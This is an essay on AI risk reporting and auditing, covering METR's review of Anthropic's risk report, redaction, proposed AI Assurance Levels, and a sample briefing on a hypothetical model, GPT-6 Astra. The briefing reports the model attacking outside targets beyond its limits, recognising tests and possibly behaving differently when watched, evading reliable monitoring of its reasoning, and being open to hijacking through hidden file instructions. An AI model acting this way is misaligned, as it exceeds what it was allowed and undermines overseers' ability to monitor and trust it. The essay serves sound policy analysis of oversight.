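Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, because too few people had answered and the questions weren't detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields. If METR and Anthropic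 had each published only a risk level, they would have appeared to agree completely.

How much a reviewer can find out and publish depends on the terms of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

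In the same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. It also required evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they assess. METR then assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff saw far more than before, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said its heavy redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers, and METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

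Redaction on that scale is avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents inside the companies. Except where the report noted otherwise, no company withheld anything important to METR's conclusions.

Readers of a heavily redacted review have to trust the reviewer instead of the company. This is usually an improvement, since a reviewer like METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. But readers still can't check the answer, and the press may shorten it as drastically as it would a company's. On the day METR published its findings about Anthropic's research, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarized them as showing that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, though METR was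 less certain.

### Whether audit levels bring tiers back

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose turning such reviews into a regular system. Auditors with secure access to private information would check a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use. Each audit report would state its scope, conclusions and reasoning. A conclusion would lapse when its main assumptions stopped being true, since a company can change a model within days.

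Each report would also carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels they rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

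These levels are tiers that rate the audit rather than the company, much as the IPCC's confidence scale rates the support for a finding. Suppose an AAL-1 audit of one company finds no serious problems and an AAL-2 audit of another finds two. The second company's auditors looked harder, so it may be no more dangerous than the first. An official who knows only the levels might instead assume that a company with an AAL-2 audit is safer. Always printing the level next to the main findings would prevent much of this confusion.

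The levels could also become targets. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems. If a contract demands AAL-2, companies will have a reason to look for the cheapest and friendliest auditor who can provide it. The proposal includes standard terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and an oversight body modelled on the American board that oversees auditors of company accounts. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". An overseer would help prevent this, but it would add another layer to what Power called the control of control, and it too could end up checking only procedures.

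Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already assess AI models, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. Their case for access is still persuasive, because public information rarely shows exactly how a test was run or whether a company withheld a bad result.

### One model, reported twice

Suppose the tax office's minister has to decide whether to let GPT-6 Astra work on the office's software. An adviser who must fit the evidence into one letter might write:

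> GPT-6 Astra: C+

The adviser could defend that grade, since Astra seems better behaved than its predecessor but is harder to monitor and much better at hacking. The minister could reasonably take it as a yes or a no. With half a page, the adviser could write this instead:

> **Should GPT-6 Astra work on the tax office's software?**
>
> Astra should work on copies of the code with no internet connection, but not yet on any system that holds taxpayers' records. It can break into well-protected networks (high confidence). In government tests it took over a simulated company network in every run it completed, although nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave Astra extra access. It will probably keep to clear limits (low confidence). It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 test runs when internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, but in 2 of 500 when the instructions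 ruled out internet access more explicitly. In the developer's own simulations, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about once in 1,600 tasks, half as often as for the previous model. Astra often recognises tests, so it may behave differently at work. Staff could miss misconduct, as the developer admits that Astra's written reasoning is now a much less reliable guide to misbehaviour. Outsiders could hijack Astra through instructions hidden in a file. A testing firm estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. This advice assumes that every task states its limits and that no agent has an administrator's password. It should be reviewed after three months of use, or before switching to another model.

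The minister can read this summary in a minute or two, but the adviser needs much longer to write it and has to know what the minister is deciding. It leaves out Astra's High rating for biology, which matters little to a tax office but a great deal to a public health minister. Nobody could build a league table from summaries like this one, because each is written to answer a different question.

The summary still includes the adviser's judgement, but the minister can see where. Another expert could argue that two breaches in 500 runs deserve more than low confidence, or that even copies of the code are too sensitive to share. The recommendation also includes an enforceable rule, since an inspector can check whether the agents have an internet connection without knowing how Astra works.
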